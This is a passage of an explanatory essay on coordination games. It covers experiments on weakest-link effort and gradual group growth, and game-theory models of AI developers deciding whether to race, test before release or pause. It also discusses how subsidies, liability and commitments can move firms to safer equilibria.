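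Suppose the test costs all ten firms the same amount, but each firm has only its own estimate of that cost. If all nine rivals adopt the test, it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 to a firm before its cost, so a firm whose estimate is above 8.1 never adopts. A firm whose estimate is just below 8.1 expects about half its rivals to have estimates above 8.1 and stay out, so it stays out too. Firms with slightly lower estimates then have the same reason to stay out, and so on down the scale. At the other end, a firm whose estimate is below zero adopts whatever the others do, which encourages firms with slightly higher estimates to adopt, and so on up the scale.

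The two chains of reasoning lead to the same cost, 4.05. A firm whose estimate is exactly 4.05 is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten estimates. Rivals with lower estimates adopt, so every number of adopting rivals from zero to nine is equally likely. The average is 4.5, which makes the test worth 4.05 to the firm.

If the firms knew the cost exactly, both equilibria would exist at any cost between 0 and 8.1. With small private errors, the firms adopt if the cost is below 4.05 and stay out if it is above, so there is a coordination failure between 4.05 and 8.1. Just above 4.05, a small subsidy could fix this. If the test costs 4.1, offering each of the ten firms slightly more than 0.05 would be enough, for a total of about 0.5, whereas paying the first five firms one after another would cost 11.5.

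This remedy works only if firms reason as carefully as the model assumes and rely mainly on their own estimates. If a published figure is much more accurate than those estimates, all firms start from nearly the same number, and both equilibria can return.

Goeree and Holt distinguish static theories, such as risk dominance, from dynamic ones, in which people adapt from round to round. Experiments give reason to use both, because people's first choices vary widely and their later choices depend on what they have seen.

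### How large groups fall to the lowest effort

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known evidence, from a game played by groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University. Each student chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A student earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. Because everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort, this is a weakest-link game, like the sea wall with separate owners.

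| Student's own effort | Lowest effort in group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and all the students would prefer that everyone choose level 7. But Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that 72 per cent of them had fallen to level 1 within ten rounds. They understood the game, since 84 per cent chose level 7 at once when the experimenters made effort free, and 96 per cent did so by the fifth round. When effort cost money again, 84 per cent dropped to level 1 within five rounds.

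Doubt about what the other students will choose can explain the fall. Level 7 pays 0.60 more than level 1 if everyone else also chooses 7, and 0.60 less if anyone chooses 1. A student who considers only these two levels should choose 7 only if the chance that all the others will do so is at least 50 per cent. With 15 others deciding independently, reaching that chance requires each of them to choose 7 with a probability of about 95.5 per cent. If the student instead thinks every number of 7s among the others, from 0 to 15, is equally likely, the chance that all 15 choose 7 is only one in sixteen.

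With a single partner, the chance under the same assumption is one in two, which is just enough. Larger groups should therefore do worse, and in experiments they do. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collected results after five rounds from several similar experiments.

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
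| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Pairs did better than risk dominance alone would predict, probably because the same two people kept playing together, so one could keep choosing 7 until the other followed. When Van Huyck and colleagues gave students a new partner every round, Crawford found no clear trend in their effort.

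Smaller groups coordinate more easily in a weakest-link game, because each extra player adds another chance of a low choice without increasing the others' benefit. In the ten-firm industry, by contrast, reducing the number of firms to five eliminated the safe equilibrium.

Groups are also less likely to collapse if one low choice does little damage. In further experiments that Crawford describes, pay depended on the group's median effort instead of the lowest. With three minor exceptions, each group settled at its initial median. The safe equilibrium of the ten-firm industry can likewise survive four firms lapsing, since the six remaining adopters are enough to bring them back. Most industries are probably closer to this case than to a pure weakest-link game, so the collapse of the student groups is best read as a worst case.

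### Repairing a failure with pay and messages

Firms considering a new safety practice often start when few have adopted it. *It's What You Say Not What You Pay* (Brandts and Cooper, 2005) studied how a group can recover from such a start, using 86 experimental firms with four employees each. Each employee chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours a week. An employee received 200 points, lost 5 for each hour of hard work, and earned a bonus for each hour of hard work by the firm's least hardworking employee.

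The bonus was 6 points for the first ten rounds, and by the tenth round the lowest effort was zero in 77 of the 86 firms. A manager, usually another participant, then took over for up to 20 rounds and could raise the bonus.

At a bonus of 6, an employee who goes from 0 to 10 hours loses 50 points if any colleague stays at zero and gains only 10 if all three follow. The increase is worthwhile only if each colleague is at least about 94 per cent likely to follow. At a bonus of 14, the possible gain rises to 90 points and the required probability for each colleague falls to about 71 per cent. After ten rounds of failed coordination, employees had little reason to be even that confident.

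In some firms the manager could only change the bonus. In others the manager could also send messages, and in a third group the employees could reply. Average bonuses were similar in all three groups, but effort and earnings were higher with one-way messages than without messages, and higher still when employees could reply. The most effective kinds of message raised managers' profits by over 30 per cent on average. Raising the bonus reduced profits slightly, because it cost managers more than the extra effort brought in.

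The best messages were simple. The manager asked everyone for high effort, explained that they would all gain from it, and assured them that they were well paid. Employees helped most by advising the manager on how to approach their colleagues.

Managers wrote their own messages, however, so part of the apparent effect of a good message may come from having a capable manager. The comparison between firms with and without messages is more reliable, although Brandts and Cooper had to adjust statistically for an uneven split of the sessions between Cleveland and Barcelona. In 22 of the 86 firms, some with messages and some without, the lowest effort stayed at zero to the end.

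In a related experiment, Brandts and Cooper (2006) found that paying people more to coordinate improved coordination, and that large increases helped no more than small ones. Once people had coordinated on a higher effort, cutting the pay had little effect. This supports the idea that a temporary subsidy can permanently move a group to a better equilibrium.

The Texas students went back to low effort as soon as effort cost money again, which seems to contradict this. One possible explanation is that choosing level 7 when effort is free doesn't show who would choose it when effort costs money. People who coordinate for a modest bonus, by contrast, have seen one another take a risk. If this explanation is right, a government that paid the entire cost of a safety practice might learn little about whether firms would continue it without the money.

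The employees in Brandts and Cooper's experiment could see only the lowest effort in their firm. Brandts and Cooper say that when employees can see each colleague's choice, one or more often raise their own effort sharply, presumably to lead the others, and that this works reasonably well. Some people evidently move first in the hope of being followed, as the far-sighted firms do in the ten-firm example, provided that others can see them.

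### Groups that grow one member at a time

Weber suggested that large organisations can coordinate because they start small, when coordination is easy, and new members then learn what the existing ones do. To test this, he used the same game as van Huyck and colleagues but with every payoff 0.40 lower. Five groups played with 12 members from the start. Another 12 groups began with two active members, and the other ten joined later, almost always one at a time, on a schedule that everyone knew. In nine of these groups the newcomers had watched the earlier results, and in three they had waited in another room and did not know the results.

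The table gives the lowest effort in each group in its fourth round with all 12 members.

| How the group reached 12 members | Lowest effort in each group |
|---|---|
| Started with 12 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grew, newcomers knew the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grew, newcomers did not know it | 1, 1, 1 |

The group of 12 that was still at level 4 later fell to level 1 also. Three of the nine groups with informed newcomers played at level 7 for at least two rounds with all 12 members. Weber says no earlier experiment had achieved this in a large group without communication. The groups with informed newcomers that eventually failed stayed above level 1 until they had at least nine members.

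The payoffs and the final size were the same in all three conditions, though the grown groups played for 22 rounds instead of 12. With only 17 groups, the statistical support is weak. When Weber treated each group as a single observation, the one-sided p-values were just under 0.1 for the comparison with groups that started large and just under 0.07 for the comparison with groups that had uninformed newcomers.

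Growth itself put coordination at risk. A group's lowest effort fell 34 times, and 24 of those falls coincided with the arrival of a new member. One group came to expect a fall of one level whenever somebody joined, and its members began to lower their effort in advance. In another of Weber's experiments, participants acting as managers decided when to add members. All four managers expanded too quickly and saw effort drop, but two started again, grew more slowly, and reached 12 members at effort levels 6 and 7.

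People can also manage growth without a schedule or a manager. *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017) reports a game in which larger groups could earn more and participants could leave groups or merge them. Large groups with efficient outcomes became the norm in most of the experiment's communities. These groups grew from small ones that had set a standard of high effort and whose members did not panic when effort briefly dipped.

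Gradual uptake was easier in these experiments than it would be in most industries. People waiting to join one of Weber's groups did it no harm, but firms that have not adopted a safety practice are already competing with those that have. A few firms could copy Weber's groups only if they benefited from one another's efforts regardless of what outsiders did, for example by sharing test results or the cost of an evaluator. Weber also points out that his results do not show how to raise effort in a large group already stuck at a low level.

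### Raising the requirement in small steps

A practice can also spread gradually if all firms take part from the start but do only a little at first. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, tested this with groups of four that stayed together for 12 rounds. In each round, members decided whether to contribute a required amount, and the contributions paid off only if all four contributed. The first six rounds differed between groups, but in the last six every group faced the same high requirement.

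| Requirement in the first six rounds | Groups succeeding at the end |
|---|---|
| Rose in small steps | 61.1% |
| Low, followed by one jump | 33.3% |
| High from the start | 16.7% |

By the end, all the groups were the same size, faced the same payoffs and had played the same number of rounds, so their early requirements probably caused the difference in results. Groups that jumped straight from the low requirement to the high one did only about half as well as those that climbed in steps, so practice at low stakes was not enough by itself. Climbing in steps probably worked better because people will risk a small amount on the others, and each success makes them confident enough to risk slightly more. Contributing nothing was the risk-dominant choice throughout, so the gradual groups show that past success can outweigh risk dominance.

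The benefit faded when the experimenters placed people in new groups. Participants had apparently learned to trust particular partners, not people in general. Companies that deal with one another for years may therefore gain more from small steps than those in an industry where firms constantly enter and leave. However, Ye and colleagues cite an experiment with subsidies in which a quick change worked better.

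Participants who faced the high requirement from the start were not punished for ignoring it, so their groups resemble companies that sign an ambitious pledge without enforcement. Their 16.7 per cent success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often a simultaneous mandate would succeed. A mandate with a large enough fine makes adoption worthwhile whatever other companies do. The closest laboratory case is the version of the Texas game with free effort, in which almost everyone chose the highest level within five rounds. Small steps are therefore most useful where nobody can impose a penalty.

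### Two developers in a race

In most of these games, once a group had reached high effort, nobody gained by lowering their effort alone. An AI developer may gain by being the only one to cut corners, because it can then overtake more careful competitors. To study this, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired up people recruited online and asked each to represent a company in a race for "technological supremacy" (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*).

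In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned the player 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the rival did. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

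Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For example, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds at a maximum risk of 60 per cent had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

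If players could only be always safe or always unsafe, "all safe" and "all unsafe" would both be equilibria in the 60 and 90 per cent versions, since both versions fall within the range described earlier, about 51.5 to 92.1 per cent. Against a rival who is equally likely to be always safe or always unsafe, safe play earns 32.2 points on average, while unsafe play earns 94.8 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Safety is therefore risk-dominant only if the maximum risk exceeds about 66 per cent, as it does in the 90 per cent version but not in the 60 per cent version.

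| Maximum risk | Expected earnings, always safe | Expected earnings, always unsafe | Participants | Observed share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.2 | 85.3 | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 32.2 | 37.9 | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 32.2 | 9.5 | 136 | 56.4% |

The observed shares, which cover the second round onwards, did not match this prediction. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the hypothesis that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not. Unsafe play was somewhat more common in the 10 per cent version, which they added later, though the difference was only just significant.

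Real players could also change course during the race, so "all safe" is no longer an equilibrium if players promise safety unconditionally, because each could gain from a little unsafe play. For example, if the race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival always plays safe, a player who is unsafe once and safe afterwards wins by half a step with only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. That player expects to earn about 99 points, compared with 59 from playing safe throughout.

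Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies, two unconditional and two that copied the rival's last move. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium among these was to start safe and then copy the rival. At 10 and 60 per cent, the equilibrium strategies started with an unsafe move and led to unsafe play throughout. This theory also predicts a large difference between 60 and 90 per cent, which the participants did not show.

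After the registered hypotheses failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that the odds of a participant playing unsafe were roughly twice as high after the rival had done so. This looks like strategic complementarity, even though a rival's unsafe move changed only the race for the prize, not the immediate gain from playing unsafe. But the two players in a pair shared a history, so the figures do not show that one player's move caused the other's. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the model that the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for general differences between pairs.

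The paper takes its title from falling behind, but the evidence on this is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those further behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but this was significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe. Together, the measured factors explained little of the variation in people's choices. The experiment therefore gives moderate support to the idea that unsafe moves provoke unsafe replies, and only a hint that players who are behind take more risks.

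### From students to companies

Most participants in these experiments were students, and the stakes were small. A Texas student could earn about $6 to $35 in a typical two-hour session, and the online racers received at most £5 on top of a fixed £2. A company with billions at stake would analyse its choice more carefully. It might also be more cautious about relying on rivals, if firms behave like the groups of four that did badly when the requirement was high from the start.

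The coordination experiments are most informative about beliefs. The experimenters guaranteed that high effort would be an equilibrium, so when groups failed to reach it, the most likely cause was doubt about what other people would do. Executives face the same kind of doubt, and neither intelligence nor money removes it. But the experiments cannot show whether a particular safety practice has a safe equilibrium in a real industry, because that depends on that industry's costs and profits.

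Being unable to communicate probably made coordination harder for most of these groups than it would be for companies, which can make public statements and meet through trade bodies. But competition law limits what companies may agree to, and Weber notes that large groups find coordination difficult even when they can communicate. A government can address all the firms at once. Like the manager in Brandts and Cooper's experimental firms, it is an outsider that benefits if the group coordinates, and Brandts and Cooper themselves draw the parallel with governments whose industries fail to coordinate.

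Coordination was also easier in the laboratory because participants in the minimum-effort games learned the true lowest effort after each round. A developer cannot easily check how thoroughly a rival tested its model, and may doubt a published account. Weber's three groups with uninformed newcomers all fell to the lowest effort level, so gradual uptake probably depends on whether firms can see what earlier adopters actually do.

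The race also left out harm to other people. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an accident with an AI system could injure people who had no part in the company's decision. Participants chose unsafe development more than half the time even though they bore all the risk themselves. Companies that could pass some of it on to others would have even less reason to be careful.

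Exact success rates are unlikely to carry over to firms, since they differed even between groups of students. Students playing managers in Barcelona did significantly worse than those in Cleveland at the same task, mainly in the versions with messages, because they wrote different kinds of messages.

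## AI firms deciding when to release

Writers disagree about which kind of game AI firms are playing, since nobody knows exactly what each firm would gain or lose by holding back. econlife's *When AI Meets the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to Anthropic and OpenAI. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* applies it to the race to build AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Others think each firm would hold back if it could count on its rivals to do the same.

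An agreement among AI firms to delay release would need permanent enforcement if each firm would still gain by releasing while the others wait. If each firm prefers to wait as long as the others do, the agreement would need only enough mutual confidence to start. Models of AI competition suggest that either case is possible, depending mainly on how much a firm gains by being first and who bears the losses if its product is unsafe.

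### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, so e measures how much the teams mind losing to one another.

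Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all n teams choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

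s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this number is above 1.

When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. If two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 0.5), they choose full safety. If two teams with e = 1 learn their own capabilities before choosing, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks.

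This version of the model has only one equilibrium in which all the teams act alike. If the teams agreed on a higher level of safety, each would gain by lowering its own, so the agreement would need enforcement. Armstrong and colleagues gave an early formal account of a race in which only the less safe outcome is stable.

### What would help companies to cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when companies could escape such a race. The three researchers, then at OpenAI, listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

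- The companies trust one another.
- They gain a lot if they all cooperate.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- A company gains little by failing to return the others' cooperation.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

A safe equilibrium between two firms exists only if a firm earns more from joint caution than from exploiting a cautious rival, which depends on the second and fourth of these conditions. The third and fifth affect how much trust the firms need before they will risk being cautious, but trust alone cannot sustain caution when exploitation earns more, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

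Askell and colleagues proposed that companies correct misconceptions about AI development, share research, open more of their work to oversight and reward one another for following safety standards. They also doubted that being first is always an advantage, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and wait for clearer rules, and AI development may have no definite end point. They therefore described their assumption that being first brings at least a moderate advantage as one of the more pessimistic cases.

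### When pausing becomes an equilibrium

The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models the disagreement with explicit payoffs. Two sides, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to build an AI far more capable than people. The first side to succeed loses control of its AI with probability q, in which case both sides lose d. Otherwise, it gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each is equally likely to succeed first, so the possible gain and loss of W cancel out on average.

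| | The other side builds | The other side pauses |
|---|---|---|
| This side builds | −qd | (1 − q)W − qd |
| This side pauses | −(1 − q)W − qd | 0 |

If the other side builds, this side does better by building too. The possible disaster costs it qd either way, but by building it avoids being the certain loser. If the other side pauses, building pays only if (1 − q)W is greater than qd, which means that q is below

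W/(W + d).

When the chance of disaster is below a certain threshold, the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, there are two equilibria, one in which both pause and one in which both build. The threshold is 10 per cent if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The essay notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have each put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. It concludes that an agreement to pause is feasible and that the hard part is assuring each side that the other will pause too.

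A reader of the essay replied that the benefit of winning might be as large as the harm from a disaster, for example to an executive who expects advanced AI to prevent death from ageing. If the two are equal, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

Another objection is that a safe equilibrium can exist but be hard to reach. With the essay's payoffs, a side should pause only if it thinks the other side's chance of pausing is greater than (1 − q)W/(qd).

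| Chance of disaster (q), with d nine times W | Confidence in the other side needed to pause |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

At the essay's threshold, a side would have to be certain that the other would pause before pausing itself. The chance of disaster must exceed about 18 per cent before the required confidence falls below 50 per cent, which makes pausing risk-dominant.

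Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make the strongest version of this objection in *Racing to Ruin*, although they were not responding to the essay. They agree that when the danger is high enough, a firm prefers to stop if its rival stops too. But in their model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria.

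The essay's payoffs also assume that a second builder adds no danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on a similar "cancellation effect" to explain why firms might rush to deploy AI even when they expect to lose from doing so. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing leaves less time for caution. Suppose a lone builder has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and d is again nine times W. If a second builder raised the chance above 20 per cent, a side would do better to stay out even if the other side was building.

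Public statements do little to settle which game the firms are in. Fudenberg and Koh recall that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. Like the hockey players' votes for a helmet rule, these statements do not show whether a firm would keep to the pause once its rivals had stopped. The speed of current development does not prove that racing is in the firms' interest either, since, as AI Impacts points out, people can race even when it is not.

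### Releasing now or testing first

Companies more often decide whether to release a new AI system now or test it first than whether to build AI at all. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice for two firms over two periods. Each firm's system is unsafe with probability λ. The two systems are likely to share flaws because developers use similar methods, so the model includes a correlation ρ between their risks, ranging from 0 (independent risks) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe).

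A firm that releases in the first period learns at once whether its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for the harm it is liable for. A firm that waits spends the first period testing. The test detects an unsafe system with probability β and never rejects a safe one. Two firms that release together split the market equally. If one releases first and its system is safe, it keeps a share k > 1/2 of the market when the other enters.

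Suppose the market yields 100 million dollars in profit per period and an unsafe system on the market costs its makers 140 million in total. The systems have a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe and share every flaw, tests detect every unsafe system, and the first mover keeps 80 per cent of the market. The table shows one firm's expected profit over both periods, in millions.

| | The rival releases now | The rival waits |
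|---|---|---|
| This firm releases now | 15 | 20 |
| This firm waits | 10 | 25 |

If both release now, each earns 50 in each period if the systems are safe and loses 70 if they are not, for an average of 15. If both wait, they release only safe systems, and each earns 50 half the time, for an average of 25. A lone early releaser earns 100 and then 80 if its system is safe but bears the whole loss of 140 if it is not, for an average of 20. Its rival earns 20 half the time, for an average of 10.

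Both firms releasing now and both firms waiting are therefore equilibria, and both firms prefer the one in which they wait. Choi and colleagues call the other equilibrium a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. A firm gains 5 by waiting if it is sure its rival will wait, and 5 by releasing if it is sure its rival will release. Because these gains are equal, neither choice is risk-dominant, but a small change in any of the payoffs would make one of them risk-dominant.

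### The conditions for each outcome

When tests are perfect, two quantities determine the outcome. One is the expected profit in the first period from releasing alone. If profits and liability are measured in units of the market's profit per period, this is

E = (1 − λ) − λL,

where L is the liability. In the example it is −0.2, a loss of 20 million. The other is the expected gain in the second period from having been first,

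G = δm(k − ½),

where m is the probability that both systems are safe and δ is the weight a firm gives to the second period. With δ equal to 1, as in the example, G is 0.15, or 15 million.

If the rival waits, a firm that releases early bears the whole expected loss of 20 to gain 15. If the rival releases too, they share the loss, and each bears only 10 to gain the same 15. There are three possible results when E is negative:

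| Gain from being first | Equilibrium | Result for the firms |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than the full loss | Both release early | Race to the bottom, with no other equilibrium |
| Between half the loss and the full loss | Both release early, or both wait | Race to the bottom if they fear missing out |
| Smaller than half the loss | Both wait | Highest joint profit |

The next table shows how much each number in the example would have to change, with the others held fixed, to remove one of the equilibria.

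| Number changed, with its value in the example | Only waiting | Either outcome | Only early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover's later market share (80%) | below 70% | 70 to 90% | above 90% |
| Liability for an unsafe system (140 million) | above 160 million | 130 to 160 million | below 130 million |
| Correlation between the systems' safety (1) | below 0.33 | above 0.33 | never |
| Unsafe systems detected by tests (100%) | never | above 93% | below 93% |

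A lower correlation helps because a firm with a safe system is then less likely to face a safe rival later, so it gains less by claiming the market first. Better tests can create a safe equilibrium, but in this example they never remove the unsafe one, because a firm that expects its rival to release early earns more by releasing early too.

A government could move the firms to the safe equilibrium by fining early release slightly more than 5 million, and could drop the fine if the firms carried the habit of waiting over to their next systems. A binding public promise to wait by one firm would also be enough, since the other would then earn 25 million by waiting and 20 million by releasing. An ordinary announcement is weaker because the firm can abandon its plan to wait at any time.

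If the first mover kept 95 per cent of the market, the firms would be in a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that released early while its rival waited would earn 27.5, more than the 25 it would earn if both waited. The fine would have to exceed 2.5 to keep both firms waiting, and 12.5 to persuade a firm to wait while its rival released.

These results depend heavily on how the firms divide the cost of harm. Choi and colleagues assume that each firm's liability is proportional to its market share, which is reasonable for everyday harm to customers. But one dangerous system could cause a catastrophe even if its maker had few customers. If each firm in the example had to pay the full 140 million for its own unsafe system, each would lose 20 million on average if both released early, and a firm would be better off waiting even if its rival released. With perfect tests, the case with two equilibria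 would then disappear.

### When firms wait for somebody else to go first

Competition can also make firms wait longer than they would like. Suppose the first mover in the example keeps only 60 per cent of the market and tests detect 80 per cent of unsafe systems. The payoffs, in millions, are now as follows.

| | The rival releases now | The rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| This firm releases now | 15 | 10 |
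| This firm waits | 20 | 12.4 |

Because the two systems share every flaw, a firm can learn whether its own system is safe more reliably by watching its rival's release than by running its own test. Each firm therefore waits for the other to take the risk, although both would earn more if both released. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which early release is the cooperative choice. Choi and colleagues call the result insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only from the firms' point of view. Society is better off when both wait if the harm to the public is large enough and the future does not count for much more than the present.

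To compare these problems, Choi and colleagues set liability equal to one period's profit from the whole market and weight both periods equally. Under these assumptions, which problem can arise depends on the chance that a system is unsafe and on the first mover's share.

| What can go wrong for the firms | First mover keeps 60% | First mover keeps 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | 50 to 55% chance of being unsafe | 50 to 62% |
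| Insufficient entry | 55 to 73% | 62 to 73% |
| Neither | above 73% | above 73% |

Within each range, the problem arises only for some combinations of test quality and correlation. The table assumes that when there are two equilibria, firms settle in the better one. Without that assumption, a race to the bottom can also occur in the range for insufficient entry. When the risk is above 73 per cent, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or coordinate.

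These chances of being unsafe would be implausibly high for most products, but they follow from the low liability. Releasing a system early makes an expected loss in the first period if λ, the chance that it is unsafe, is greater than 1/(1 + L), where L is the liability as a multiple of one period's profit. Raising L from 1 to 9 therefore lowers the limit from 50 to 10 per cent. Below this limit, both firms release immediately. This is also the best outcome for them jointly, so they have no better equilibrium to agree on, and an agreement between them would not protect the public.

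Setting the right liability therefore matters even without competition. Choi and colleagues find that firms' joint interests match society's if liability equals D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm and C is the benefit to consumers, both relative to profit. If consumers gain twice as much as the firm and an unsafe system would do 600 million dollars of harm, the right liability is 200 million dollars. The firm then bears a third of the harm, the same as its share of the benefit.

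The size of the first-mover advantage is harder to judge. Choi and colleagues expect it to be substantial because users supply data that improve a system, AI helps its developers build the next version, and customers find it hard to switch. Lawfare published the opposing argument that rivals quickly copy AI advances and that a leader's racing ahead often helps them catch up. Nobody has measured the advantage well enough to show whether firms have one equilibrium or two.

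Two simplifications also limit what the model can show about severe risks. A firm that releases early can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and stop any further harm, so early release is a useful experiment. If nobody could undo the damage, the firm would learn nothing useful from it. The firms also make only one decision about waiting, whereas those in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can change their speed at any moment.

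### Dividing resources between speed and safety

A firm can also neglect safety without releasing early, by moving staff and computers from safety work to faster development. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed gives a firm a better chance of reaching AGI first, but it leaves less for safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely when AGI arrives.

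Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda find that spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely. They also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where both work, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it might as well try to win.

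Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues refer to "the equilibrium allocation" between speed and safety, which suggests that each market has only one, though their abstract does not rule out others. Their explanation of the danger does not depend on a second, safer equilibrium that the firms have failed to reach. A much simpler race, with invented numbers, shows why there may be only one equilibrium.

Suppose each firm chooses a speed, and its chance of finishing first is its share of the total speed. Its speed is also the percentage chance that it causes a catastrophe if it wins. Winning safely is worth 100, and a catastrophe costs every firm 900. In the equilibrium where all n firms choose the same speed, the chance of catastrophe is (n − 1)/(11n − 1).

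| Firms | Chance of catastrophe | Expected payoff per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 6.3% | −25.0 |
| 5 | 7.4% | −48.1 |
| 10 | 8.3% | −65.1 |

With three or more firms, each would be better off if the race had never started, but dropping out alone would not help a firm. If one of three firms left and the other two kept their speed, its expected loss would rise from 25 to 56, because it would still face the danger and could no longer win.

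With two firms, each slows down when the other does, but by less. If one commits to a speed of 2.5 instead of 4.8, its rival's best response is to slow from 4.8 to about 3.6. This strategic complementarity is too weak to meet Cooper and John's condition for two equilibria, and there is only one.

The commitment still helps both firms. The firm that commits expects to earn 12.0 instead of 4.8, and its rival expects to earn 28.6. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that a firm's credible commitment to caution can slow its competitors and leave all the firms better off, including the one that commits. The firm has to bind itself, though, because once its rival has slowed down, the firm would gain by speeding up again.

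A rule that held both firms to a speed of 2.5 would give each 26.3. The committed firm would much prefer this to slowing down alone, which may be why companies that compete hard also ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School that such requests need not be purely public-spirited, since common limits reduce the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. In the simplified race, however, a firm that broke the rule while its rival obeyed would get 28.6, so the rule would work only while someone enforced it.

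Fewer firms would also make the race safer, but limiting their resources would not always do so. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the chance of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size. According to the Harris School's account, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can spend more on safety without giving up speed. A government that restricted computing power could therefore make developers less safe if few firms were competing. A cautious public project could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to slow down.

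## AI firms deciding how fast to develop

In most of the models above, each firm chooses once, so it cannot respond when a rival speeds up. Real developers can change speed from month to month and can see some of what their competitors are doing. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this situation in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were publicly supporting a slowdown. They find that racing (developing as fast as possible) and pacing (keeping to the speed at which safety work advances) can both be equilibria, but only when the danger is in a middle range. If the danger is lower, firms earn more by racing, even if they could all agree to slow down. If firms can hide their progress for long enough, the pacing equilibrium can disappear, leaving them in a prisoner's dilemma.

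### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

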